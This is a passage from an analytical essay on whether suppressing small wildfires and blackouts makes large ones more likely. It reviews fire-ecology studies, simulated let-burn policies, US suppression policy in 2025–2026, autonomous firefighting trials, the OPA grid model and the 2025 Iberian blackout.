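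Managers can also light fires themselves in suitable weather (prescribed burning). Davis and colleagues cite substantial evidence that this makes later wildfires less severe in dry forests, especially after thinning. Whether it restores the old forest is less clear. *Repeated burns fail to restore pine regeneration* (2023) reports two decades of results from an experiment at Teakettle, a research forest in the southern Sierra Nevada. Four years after repeated burns, there were modestly more sugar pine seedlings and many more of incense-cedar, which tolerates shade, but no significant difference in Jeffrey pine. In every treatment, seedlings of shade-tolerant trees far outnumbered those of pines. So managers can reduce fuel in a few years, but the fire-resistant trees may take decades to return or may never do so.

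Prescribed burns can escape too, and the fuel that makes them necessary also makes them dangerous. *Forest Fire/Wildfire Protection* (Gorte, 2005) records that a prescribed burn got out of control in May 2000 and destroyed 239 homes in Los Alamos, on the edge of the Jemez Mountains.

The larger difficulty is treating enough land. In 2019, California was still far below its goal of treating a million acres, according to Shive (2025), in *Leveraging wildfire to augment forest management and amplify forest resilience*. Wildfires cover much more ground, and some burn mildly enough to have the same effect as treatment. Greenler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Too hot, too cold, or just right*, warn that wildfires can also burn too severely, or too weakly to thin a dense forest. Much therefore depends on whether managers can predict which fires will help.

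### Where the effect is weak or disputed

Everything so far concerns forests that used to burn often and mildly. Researchers have argued for decades about whether suppression matters in chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich compared satellite images of both sides of the Mexican border. He found fewer and larger fires in southern California, where agencies fought them, than in Baja California, where agencies mostly did not. He concluded that suppression had replaced a fine patchwork of young and old shrubs with large, continuous stands that carry large fires.

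Jon Keeley and C. J. Fotheringham disputed this around 2000. They pointed out that very large fires had burned in southern California before anyone could suppress them effectively, and that the records showed no later shift towards larger ones. The worst fires spread in the hot, dry Santa Ana winds from the interior, which drive fire through young shrubs as well as old ones. Differences in winds and land use between the two sides of the border also weaken the border comparison. Keeley and Fotheringham have the stronger case for the most destructive fires, because Minnich's account relies on young shrubs to stop a fire, and they seldom do so in Santa Ana winds. Chaparral near cities may even burn too often, because a growing population starts more fires, and shrubs that burn again too soon can give way to grass.

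High subalpine forests are another exception. Their spruce, fir and lodgepole pine naturally burn at long intervals, in fires that kill most of the trees. If such a forest burns once every 200 years on average, a century of perfect suppression prevents an average of half a fire at any one place, so fuel has little time to move outside its usual range. Many lodgepole pines also carry cones that open in the heat and drop their seed on the burned ground. *Can fire exclusion zones enhance postfire tree regeneration?* (2025) explains that in these forests, unlike dry ones, lowering the severity of fires cannot sustain resilience. Resilience depends on enough seed surviving and the seedlings getting enough moisture. A second fire before the young trees bear cones can interrupt this regeneration, so putting it out might protect the forest's capacity to recover.

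Even in dry forests, researchers disagree about how mild the old fires were. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes in Ponderosa Pine and Mixed-Conifer Forests* argues that many of these forests had always burned with a mixture of severities. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) reported that severe fire had increased in the dry forests of the Klamath region but not in those of the eastern Cascades, and that an apparent rise in the Sierra Nevada disappeared in more complete data. The Sierra Nevada finding no longer holds, since the severe share of burning there has risen steeply in the years since.

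This disagreement may partly reflect differences between the places studied. In Colorado's Front Range, *Historical, Observed, and Modeled Wildfire Severity in Montane Forests* (2014) found that fire severity had increased most below about 2,200 metres. Past fires across the region had varied in severity, and even at low elevations some steep or north-facing slopes had always burned rarely and severely, so a rule that the whole range needs more mild fire would be wrong for those slopes.

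The newest dispute is over giant sequoias. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* (2026) accepts that sequoia groves mostly burned at low or moderate severity in the past, with small severe patches. But sequoias hold their seed in cones that open in heat, and four years after a 2021 fire, young sequoias were abundant in a large patch that had burned at high severity. A severe fire can therefore leave plenty of seed in a sequoia grove, while the same fire in ponderosa pine would leave almost none. The seedlings will take many centuries to replace the trees that died.

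### How much is due to climate?

Calkin and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the effects of weather and fuel on fire. They modelled the area burned in each region using drought measurements for the current fire season and the year before. More area burned in dry seasons. In most regions, more also burned after a wet year, because the rain grew more grass to burn. Together, the regional models closely reproduced the national burned area, with an R² of 0.90.

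That fit depended on a third term, a step change in 1987 that the drought figures did not explain. In eight of the ten regional models, burned area jumped significantly that year, with increases ranging from nearly double in the South to almost seven times in the western Great Basin. Calkin and colleagues argue that fuel can't be responsible for a sudden jump, because it had been building up gradually for decades. They suggest that longer and more intense wet and dry spells triggered the jump in forests that already held too much fuel.

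However, a gradual cause can have a sudden effect if crews can put out fires up to some intensity but not beyond it, as in Kreider's model. Accumulating fuel could have brought many forests close to that limit before a change in the weather took them past it. In that case, the effect can't be divided into fixed shares for climate and suppression, because neither would have done as much alone.

Weather can also matter more than the condition of the forest. *Still standing* (2020) examined 23 fires in the ponderosa pine forests of the Front Range. Conifers survived on 42 per cent of the burned area, but the density of the forest before the fire only weakly predicted where they survived. Under extreme conditions, even the most open stands lost many of their trees. This is evidence against the idea that thinner forests would have escaped damage on the worst days, but it doesn't show how they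 would fare on ordinary hot days.

Climate also limits recovery. Davis and colleagues found that a single unusually hot, dry year in the first five years after a fire significantly lowered the chance of new seedlings for most species. Once a site becomes too dry for seedlings, they fail whether the fire was mild or severe. Davis and colleagues expect many sites in the Southwest and California to become that dry within a few decades. After that, milder fires could still leave old trees alive, but young trees could no longer grow back.

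## Can fire managers, or their software, choose which fires to let burn?

When lightning starts a fire in a remote forest, someone has to decide whether to fight it. If it burns, it may clear fuel that would otherwise feed a worse fire later, but it may also destroy timber or reach a town. This is a control problem with fuel as the slow variable. A manager who could solve it would let a fire burn whenever this sum is positive:

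net benefit = firefighting cost saved now − extra damage now + later firefighting cost saved + later damage avoided + change in the forest's value at the end

Nobody can observe the later terms when the fire starts, so researchers have tried to estimate them by simulation.

### What letting one fire burn is worth

Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues (2013), in *Allowing a wildfire to burn*, estimated how much letting a fire burn saves in later firefighting costs. They studied 72,164 hectares of the Deschutes National Forest in central Oregon, mostly ponderosa and lodgepole pine and fairly far from dense housing. They simulated 500 fires and gave each one 50 possible futures. Each future was a century of lightning and weather based on 25 years of local records. They ran every future twice, once with the first fire suppressed and once with it left to burn until the weather or the end of the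 season stopped it. Crews fought all later fires in both runs. Because the later lightning and weather were also the same, any difference in later costs came from how the first fire was handled.

In the model, burned ground can't carry another fire until its fuel returns, which takes 20 years in dry ponderosa pine and 50 in lodgepole pine. If lightning strikes that ground during severe weather before the fuel returns, crews don't have to fight a large fire.

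Letting the fire burn reduced the average cost of fighting later fires in 91.2 per cent of the 500 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero. The average saving over all 500 was $2.47 million, at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. Larger fires saved more because they cleared more fuel. In a few futures the later costs rose, because fine fuels that spread fire faster had grown on the burned ground.

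A manager who wanted only to minimise long-run spending on firefighting would therefore let nearly all of these fires burn. In this forest, minimising the cost of interventions leads to early suppression only if the manager plans for the short term. The savings had largely disappeared after about 25 years. If they were spread evenly over that time, a manager who looked only five years ahead would count 29 per cent of their discounted value.

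The answer changes when timber losses are included. Houtman and colleagues roughly estimated that letting a fire burn destroyed an average of $18.08 million worth of timber, even after subtracting the timber this saved from later fires. Only 23 of the 500 fires (4.6 per cent) still had a positive net benefit, and most of these were smaller fires that stayed on the ground in ponderosa pine.

They describe the timber figure as an upper bound. It assumes that the whole area grows timber for sale, with no restrictions on cutting, and that nobody salvages burned trees. So the share of fires worth letting burn could range from about 5 per cent, if burned timber is worth as much as they assumed, to about 91 per cent, if it is worth nothing. Neither figure includes smoke, wildlife or the cost of watching a fire that nobody is fighting.

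The estimate is also for letting one fire burn while crews fight every later fire. If managers let many fires burn, each one might save less, because there would be less firefighting to avoid. But repeated fires might keep fuel low for longer than one fire can.

### Computed policies

Four years later, members of the same group used the simulator to search for a whole policy. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, gave a program two choices each time lightning started a fire over 100 years: suppress it or let it burn. The program chose by working through four questions:

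1. Will rain or snow probably end the fire within eight days?
2. How much of the landscape holds a high level of fuel?
3. How dry is the fuel?
4. How close is the date to the start or end of the fire season?

An optimiser adjusted the 14 thresholds that turned the answers into a decision. Simulating one century could take seven hours, so the optimiser searched with a faster model that McGregor and colleagues had assembled from pieces of earlier runs. They repeated the search for four interest groups.

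| Group | What its reward covers | What the best policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Several public interests, but not firefighting costs | Let most fires burn |
| Timber | Timber harvest and firefighting costs | Let most fires burn |
| Home owner | Smoke and the quality of the forest for recreation | Suppressed about 80 per cent |
| Composite | All of these interests | Let most fires burn |

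The home-owner policy weighs smoke against recreation. Smoke is a reason to suppress every fire, but hikers and campers prefer open stands of old ponderosa pine, which need occasional mild fires. McGregor and colleagues ran each policy at least 50 times in the full simulator. For home owners, the selective policy clearly beat every alternative, including suppressing all fires and suppressing none. For the other three groups, the runs varied too much to show which policy was best, so the advice to let most fires burn is less certain than it looks in the table.

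The timber result seems to contradict the 2013 estimate, in which lost timber outweighed almost everything else, but the two studies treat burned timber differently. In the later study, harvests follow existing forestry rules and are often large after a fire. Assumptions about logging can therefore reverse the decision about whether to let a fire burn.

None of the four rewards includes burned houses or firefighter deaths. This omission is serious, though less so in a forest far from most homes. McGregor and colleagues also report that when the reward has a single component, the best policy tends to suppress either every fire or none. Choosing between fires makes sense only when the controller's objective includes both the harm and the good they do.

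Software can also leave a fire alone because crews are scarce. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) describes a system that assigns crews to several fires burning at once. It combines a learned model of how fires spread with an optimiser, and sends few crews or none to some fires so that others get more. The paper estimates that better assignments could save 80,000 acres (about 32,000 hectares) per summer, although the figure depends on the model of fire spread. A measure of acres saved does not count the benefit of a mild fire removing fuel.

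### Why managers suppress anyway

If a fire's escape into a nearby town would cause $250 million of damage, an average later saving of $2.47 million justifies letting the fire burn only if the chance of such an escape is below about 1 per cent. With ten times as much property at risk, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. As more people build homes in and around forests, fewer fires meet it, even if the fires are no different.

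The calculation is even less favourable for the manager. If managers let 100 such fires burn in different forests, they save the public about $247 million, but the savings are spread over decades and come from fires that never happen. If one of the 100 reaches a town, the manager who made the decision is easy to identify. People still cite the prescribed burn that escaped into Los Alamos more than 25 years ago. A manager who gets no credit for the savings and all the blame for an escape has no personal incentive to take the risk, however good the simulation. Houtman and colleagues list fear of personal liability among the barriers to letting fires burn.

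Smoke works similarly, since people complain about it within days, while the benefit of lower fuel may go to whoever lives there 15 years later. Funding has also favoured suppression. For most of the twentieth century, a 1908 law reimbursed the Forest Service for firefighting, with no effective limit on its spending. An early attack therefore cost the agency itself almost nothing, so even a small chance that a fire would escalate was enough reason to attack it early.

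Some of the caution is sensible. An unsuppressed fire that starts in July can burn until late October, but weather forecasts are useful for only about eight days ahead. A manager who lets it burn faces about three months of weather that nobody can predict, and may no longer be able to stop the fire if conditions worsen. This is why managers are especially reluctant to let fires burn early in the season.

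### US policy in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy gave managers more freedom to let fires burn from 1978, but has recently moved back towards early suppression. KPBS's *What is the 10 a.m. rule?* (2026) traces the change to political pressure for a more aggressive response. In June 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on wildfire prevention and response that opened by mentioning the Los Angeles fires of that January.

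In January 2026, the administration announced the US Wildland Fire Service, which combines the Department of the Interior's firefighting programmes. The offices involved include those of the Bureau of Land Management, the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, according to CounterPunch's *The Deadly Costs of Misguided Federal Wildfire Policy* (2026). The Forest Service, which handles most US wildfires, remains separate because Congress blocked its inclusion pending a feasibility study.

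Both organisations now have instructions to suppress fires. In April 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins told agency leaders to "accelerate initial attack and use a full suppression strategy" (*Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk*, The Daily World, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum asked for "prompt, decisive" suppression, balanced with firefighters' safety and an assessment of whether the attack would probably succeed. Federal officials said in a statement that the new service would use full suppression "for every wildfire under its management", while managers on the ground would still choose the tactics (*Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly*, WTOP News, 2026). Forest Service chief Tom Schultz told a House subcommittee on 22 July that his agency aims to contain all fires while they are small and does not let them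 burn for ecological benefit (*Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy*, Colorado Politics, 2026).

Some exceptions may remain. Richards (2026), in *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, reports that Brian Fennessy, who leads the Wildland Fire Service, argued that firefighters, not land agencies, will decide when letting a fire burn is appropriate. If so, the change matters because firefighters are held responsible for a fire that escapes this summer, while land agencies have to manage the fuel that remains when fires are put out. Steve Ellis, a retired deputy director of the Bureau of Land Management, told the Associated Press that separating firefighting from land management would make firefighting less safe and put communities at greater risk.

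The case for full suppression is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. The instructions followed a hot, dry winter across much of the West, when a fire left to burn in spring might have become uncontrollable by August. On 1 August a wind-driven fire jumped the Spokane River and destroyed more than 600 structures in the city of Spokane, Washington. Crews can do little once a fire behaves like that, so their only chance is to stop it earlier. Supporters also point to the smoke from fires that burn for weeks, and to the floods and landslides that can follow large burns. After such a dry winter, a well-designed selective policy might also suppress nearly every fire. But the instructions still apply to a remote forest in a damp year, when a fire is more likely to be mild and the case for suppressing it is much weaker.

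Full suppression also adds less protection than it might seem, because the Interior agencies already extinguished 98 per cent of the fires they handled. Stricter orders can help stop some of the other 2 per cent, but those are mostly fires that crews tried to stop and couldn't. The orders can also apply to fires that managers would once have let burn, some of which would have done good.

Sending crews to more fires also puts more people in danger. On 27 June 2026, a helicopter crew was attacking small fires in a remote area near Fruita, Colorado, when the wind rose and flames overran them. Four firefighters died. Three of the fires merged into the Snyder Fire, which burned about 11,400 hectares. Neither of the Oregon simulations accounts for the danger to crews. The deaths don't prove that the policy was at fault, since crews attacked remote fires before 2026 and officials did not at first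 say what this crew was trying to protect.

Suppressing fires need not let fuel build up if people remove the fuel some other way. Breakthrough Journal's *Trump’s Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026) reports that federal agencies have recently treated 5 to 7 million acres a year, while 117 million acres have a high or very high potential for wildfire. Treating all of that land once would take about 20 years, even if the agencies treated nothing else. In Houtman's model, fuel also takes about 20 years to return to burned ponderosa pine, so the agencies might barely have kept up in the driest forests. In 2025, however, the Forest Service's work to reduce wildfire risk fell 38 per cent below its average for the previous four years, after the agency lost almost 6,000 employees.

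### Automatic detection and suppression

Engineers are trying to make early suppression much faster. The most ambitious public test so far is XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition that began in 2023. One track asked teams to detect fires from space. The other gave each team's autonomous drones or robots ten minutes to find and put out a high-risk fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, while leaving nearby decoy fires alone.

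Mouallem (*How to win an XPRIZE*) watched the finals in Alaska in June 2026, where only three of the five finalists took part. Anduril, an American defence company, failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Nobody won the grand prize, but XPRIZE (2026) awarded $3.5 million for partial successes. Anduril received $2.2 million of this, mainly for connecting cameras, sensors and drones in one system and for the performance of its detectors. AURA Foresight detected its fire within the ten minutes. Dryad Networks demonstrated a system that linked 170 ground sensors to drones and worked from end to end without a person.

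In the space track, XPRIZE gave $1.05 million to five teams but said that technical gaps still prevent reliable, real-time fire detection from orbit. The SIRIUS Wildfire Alliance took first place by combining radar with optical images to describe fires and model their spread.

The decoys, which were barbecues and campfires with volunteers beside them, tested whether these machines could pick out the target fire, not whether they could choose to let a wildfire burn. In an early design that XPRIZE posted on its forum, the target would have differed in movement or size from decoys that were small and stationary. A system can pass such a test without estimating how much fuel surrounds a fire or whether letting it burn would help. XPRIZE's descriptions of the winning systems mention no measurement of built-up fuel and no option to leave a real wildfire alone. Modelling a fire's spread normally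 requires some estimate of fuel, but predicting where a fire will go is easier than deciding whether the forest would benefit from it. The Oregon program, which checks fuel before it decides, comes closer to choosing which fires to let burn, but only in simulation.

Some developers describe their aim in nearly the same way as one would describe that of an intervention-minimising controller. PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026) describes the drones of Data Blanket, a finalist that dropped out before the final, as offering "targeted early-stage suppression to reduce escalation". If an operator rewards such a system for preventing large fires and penalises it only slightly for each flight, the reward would favour putting out every fire it finds.

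Detection alone doesn't have this problem. A manager who sees a fire early and can follow it from hour to hour has more options, including waiting. Cheap monitoring would also lower a cost that Houtman and colleagues had to leave out. The same sensors can therefore be used to let more fires burn or to stop them all. Automatic suppression within ten minutes removes most of those options, because someone must decide in advance which fires the drones won't put out.

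Automation could still reduce total damage. If it cut the share of fires that escape from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, damage would fall unless the average escaped fire became at least four times as destructive. Fuel may not build up enough for that, since in Houtman's model a stand that reaches its mature state stays there until it burns. Drones might also weaken suppression bias, because even a fire that starts in extreme weather is small for its first ten minutes. But the fires that escaped would probably start on days when wind grounded the drones or lightning started more fires than they could reach. Those fires would burn in forests where very little had burned for decades.

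In Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023), the head of the US Fire Administration argues that machines that suppress fires automatically could free crews for prescribed burns and other work to reduce fuel. That would fix the main weakness of automatic suppression, but only if agencies paid for the work, and the Forest Service did less of it in 2025.

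The Alaska trials can't settle this, because each team had eight hours and XPRIZE measured how well the machines found and fought a fire, not what years of such suppression would do to a forest. In the next phase, teams will have 12 to 15 months to try to turn their prototypes into working products. That is still far less than the 20 years that fuel takes to return in the fastest-recovering forest in Houtman's model.

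## Does suppressing small blackouts raise the risk of large ones?

On a power grid, the slow variable is load relative to capacity. If demand grows and nobody strengthens the lines, each line runs closer to its limit, and a line that fails is more likely to overload others. Engineers restore spare capacity when they upgrade equipment, and a blackout gives them a strong reason to upgrade. If small blackouts prompt much of this work, preventing them could make a large one more likely.

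### The blackout record

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) argue in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that suppressing small blackouts could raise the risk of large ones. In the blackouts that the North American Electric Reliability Council recorded from 1984 to 1998, large blackouts were rarer than small ones, but much more common than they would be if components failed independently. Suppose one blackout in ten cuts off more than 1 gigawatt (GW). If failures were independent, only about one in ten billion would cut off more than 10 GW. Based on researchers' estimates of how quickly North American blackouts become rarer as the power lost increases, about one in a hundred would. A blackout in the northwest in August 1996 cut off 30 GW, and one in the northeast in August 2003 cut off 62 GW and 50 million people.

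The frequency of blackouts roughly follows a power law, s^(−a), where s is their size. Dobson and colleagues list estimates of a from 1.3 to 2.0 for North America, depending on the data and the measure of size, and from 1.6 to 1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. The possible benefit of preventing small blackouts depends on a. The table below divides blackouts into three bands, each covering a tenfold range of sizes, and assumes that damage is proportional to size.

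| a | Damage from the smallest band | Damage from the middle band | Damage from the largest band | Rise in the largest band that cancels the gain from eliminating the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3% | 16% | 81% | 4% |
| 1.6 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

When a is 1.6, eliminating every blackout in the smallest band would do more harm than good if it made blackouts in the largest band more than 16 per cent more frequent. The threshold is lower if damage grows faster than blackout size, as Dobson and colleagues think it may.

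The record contains little information about very small blackouts. *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* lists the criteria for a reportable event in the United States, which include an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts (MW) for more than 15 minutes, and a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. Operators could therefore become much better at preventing minor failures without any visible change in the record.

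### How the OPA model works

To find out how a grid might come to have so many large blackouts, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska built a simulation called OPA, after the three institutions. Most blackout models take the grid as fixed, whereas OPA lets it change over decades. In the version that Carreras and colleagues describe, each simulated day goes as follows:

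1. Demand rises slightly, at a rate of about 2 per cent a year, with random variation from day to day.
2. Lines fail at random. On average, one fails every nine days.
3. A program redistributes the generation and the load, and cuts off customers only where it can't avoid doing so.
4. Each line that became overloaded in the process may now fail, with a chance of about 3 per cent in a version with 2,114 lines. If any line fails, the model returns to step 3. Otherwise the cascade is over, and the power cut off by then is the size of the blackout.
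5. After a blackout, the model raises the limits of the lines involved by 7 per cent, to represent the engineers' response.

When spare generating capacity falls below 20 per cent, the model adds more after a year, whether or not there has been a blackout.

Dobson and colleagues argue that these rules drive a grid towards the critical state. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and its owners can profitably carry more load on the same lines. As spare capacity shrinks, blackouts become more frequent and prompt upgrades. The grid settles where these two pressures balance.

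### Why fewer small blackouts could mean more large ones

In OPA, line upgrades have to keep pace with demand, and only blackouts trigger them. If demand grows by 2 per cent a year and each upgrade adds 7 per cent to a line's capacity, a line whose flow grows with demand needs an upgrade every 3.4 years on average (ln 1.07 / ln 1.02). It must therefore be involved in a blackout about that often, however good the operators are. Demand growth fixes how often lines are involved in blackouts, just as the amount of sand added fixed the total number of topplings in the sandpile.

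Dobson and colleagues approximate a cascade by a simple process in which each failed line brings down λ others on average. If λ is below 1 and the cascade starts with one line, it involves 1/(1 − λ) lines on average. The frequency of cascades of r lines falls roughly as

r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), with r₀ = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ)

Cascade sizes therefore follow a power law up to about r₀, and cascades larger than that quickly become rarer. As λ approaches 1, r₀ grows without limit.

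Suppose λ is 0.8, so that the average cascade involves five lines. Operators then learn to stop half of all cascades at the first line. At first this halves the number of both blackouts and upgrades. Load then grows faster than capacity, and λ rises until the remaining cascades average ten lines and so prompt as many upgrades as before.

| | Before | Half of cascades prevented | Half prevented, and half of upgrades made on a schedule |
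|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cascades | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Average number of lines in each | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| λ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| r₀ | 43 | 187 | 43 |
| Frequency of cascades of at least 100 lines, relative to before | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The second column shows the suspected effect. There are half as many cascades, but those with at least 100 lines are about six times as frequent. In the last column, the operators do the same thing, and engineers also make half the necessary upgrades without waiting for a blackout. Large cascades are then half as frequent as before.

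Preventing small blackouts is therefore harmful in this example only because the upgrades depend on them. The calculation is crude because it gives every line the same λ and counts each line in a cascade as one upgrade. OPA is a better test because it has a real network and real power flows.

### The mitigation experiments

David Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson reported such tests in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (2011). In one experiment, overloaded lines could fail only if more than a set number were overloaded, which represents operators who can handle a few overloads at once but not many. Small blackouts became rarer, as intended, but large ones became more frequent. Dobson and colleagues had similarly reported in 2007 that an upgrade could reduce the frequency of blackouts at first but eventually make large ones more frequent.

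According to the 2011 paper, a measure can also make blackouts of every size less frequent without changing the ratio of large to small ones. The grid settles into a new balance near the critical state because demand keeps growing and owners keep using whatever spare capacity they have. The measure is still worth having because there are fewer large blackouts, but it hasn't changed what makes them possible.

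Newman and his co-authors compare the grid to a simulated forest in which trees grow at random, lightning starts fires and fire spreads from tree to tree. They add a fire brigade that can put out small fires but has no effect on large ones. Small fires become rarer, the forest grows denser and large fires become more frequent.

The comparison with fire suppression fits OPA but is less apt for a real grid. Fire removes fuel whatever anyone decides, whereas a blackout adds capacity only if a company then pays for stronger equipment, which it could have bought without the blackout. Grid managers can therefore prevent small blackouts without making large ones more likely more easily than fire managers can do the same with fires.

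The researchers prevent small blackouts by changing a rule themselves, so these experiments don't show what leads a controller to suppress disturbances early. The history of the 10 a.m. policy doesn't show this either.

### Does OPA describe a real grid?

Carreras and colleagues tested OPA against data from the western interconnection, the grid of western North America. They used three maps of it, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). On the smallest map, they looked for settings that reproduced the real data, using runs of 200,000 simulated days, or about 550 years. They then rescaled two of the settings by the number of lines and kept the others unchanged.

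The 2,504-bus model matched the data well on the distribution of blackout sizes, the number of lines lost in each blackout and the rate at which failures spread. Carreras and colleagues write that the 19,402-bus model failed "fairly badly". More than half of its lines are in branches that end without a loop, compared with 11 per cent on the smallest map. When they collapsed each branch into a single point, the model matched the data again. They then kept the branches but made overloaded lines in them a tenth as likely to fail, and the full model matched too.

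They have a physical reason for the change. Power can often go round a failed line in a loop, but a failed line in a branch always cuts someone off, and so always prompts an upgrade in OPA. However, they chose the factor of ten because it made the results fit. They call the probability a poorly determined physical parameter, and say that several combinations of settings fit the data on the smallest map about equally well. The line-failure data also came from only one utility, which they had to assume was typical of the whole interconnection.

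The match shows that OPA can produce realistic blackouts, but not that it can predict how blackouts would change if operators prevented the small ones, because the data contain no such experiment. Two versions of OPA could both reproduce today's distribution of blackouts and still predict different effects from a new policy.

We also can't tell from the distribution whether small blackouts drive upgrades. Dobson and colleagues list models with an unchanging grid that produce exponents of about 1.4 to 1.6 when the load is near a critical level. A grid could be near that level because its owners want to get the most from expensive lines, without any feedback from blackouts. The pattern could also have little to do with the state of the grid. City sizes roughly follow a power law, and a blackout that cuts off a whole city is as large as the city. Highly optimised tolerance, as in the firebreak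 model, is another possible cause.

### Upgrades that don't wait for a blackout

The main objection to OPA's result concerns step 5. Real engineers simulate the loss of lines and generators and add capacity where the grid could not withstand it, rather than waiting for customers to lose power before they strengthen a line. Dobson and colleagues themselves attribute the high reliability of transmission grids in developed countries largely to this practice. In terms of the three links set out at the start, engineers are monitoring the slow variable and maintaining it by other means.

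The OPA model adds generation whenever the margin gets too small, so preventing blackouts can't delay it. If the model upgraded lines by the same rule, the argument from lost upgrades would fail.

The objection is strong but incomplete. According to Dobson and colleagues, planning studies cover the first few likely failures in a cascade but not the long, improbable sequences that lead to the largest blackouts. Engineers may therefore learn about some weaknesses only when a real failure exposes them. A company may also find it harder to justify paying for a planned upgrade after ten quiet years.

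How much this matters should also depend on how fast demand grows. If demand grows by 0.5 per cent a year, a line in OPA would need a 7 per cent upgrade only about every 14 years. A grid with stable demand loses its margin slowly, even if its engineers learn nothing from small failures.

Researchers don't seem to have shown on any real grid that preventing small blackouts led to larger ones. This would be hard to show even if it were true. If blackouts of a certain size happen once every five years on average, researchers would need about 115 years of records under each policy being compared to detect a doubling in their frequency, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. Over that time, the equipment, demand and rules would all change for other reasons. Investigations of individual blackouts can show whether an effort to prevent one problem used up the margin needed to handle another,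 but they can't measure a change in frequency.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 is a useful test case, because operators had spent the previous half hour suppressing smaller disturbances. More than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind, because excessive voltage caused it. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

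Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter, so lines carrying little current raise the voltage.

The disturbances were oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swing rhythmically. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian Peninsula swung against the eastern end of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France took these measures:

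| Measure | How it helped with the oscillations | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting transmission lines, including ten at 400 kilovolts (kV) | Tied the regions together more firmly | Raised it, because each line carried less current |
| Reducing exports to France | Put less strain on the links between regions | Raised it, because less current crossed Spain |
| Disconnecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power | Corrected the low voltage during the swings | Raised it directly |
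| Holding the direct-current link to France at constant power | Helped to damp the swings | Little or none |

The oscillations died down. According to ESIG, a group of energy-system engineers, exchanges with France had increased again by 12:15, undoing the first reduction. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the normal range.

The voltage then began to rise. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in the next two seconds. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing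 reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect.

The emergency system then cut off customers to make up for the lost generation, as its designers had intended. This further reduced the current in the lines and again raised the voltage, which was already too high.

### How much did the damping measures matter?

ENTSO-E's panel counts the measures as one of several contributing factors. Its diagram of causes includes the lighter load on the lines after the oscillations, the fixed behaviour of wind and solar plants, conventional plants that gave too little voltage support, and the small gap in Spain between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnect. Power Magazine reports that the oscillations shaped the conditions in which the blackout began but did not directly cause it. It also reports that, in the panel's simulations, a larger reserve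 of reactive-power control could have prevented the cascade.

Bialek gives the measures more weight. He says the direct cause was an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage on a grid with inadequate voltage control. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces a similar cascade on a standard 39-bus test network and finds that a weak reactive-power response and changes in the connections between lines together degraded voltage control. A network that small can show that the mechanism can cause a cascade, but not how much it contributed in Spain.

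EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical of the operators. EPRI, an American research institute, notes that the measures treated the symptoms, since one oscillation followed another, and estimates that damping during the swings was close to zero. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have an interest in who is blamed. ENTSO-E's panel isn't fully independent either. Experts from unaffected countries led it, but its members included one from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. ENTSO-E and EPRI agree, however, that weak voltage control was central to the incident.

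The shunt reactors are the clearest sign that damping the oscillations used up a reserve. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand and didn't have time. Automatic switches would have prevented most of this loss of reserve.

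The measures may still have been right. According to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, Red Eléctrica acknowledged that the measures raised the voltage but said they were necessary to correct the oscillation. A growing oscillation can also disconnect plants and split a grid. Nobody can know what would have happened without the measures, so it is fairer to criticise the lack of a safe way to damp the swings than the operators' decision to respond to them.

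### A trade-off over minutes is not erosion over years

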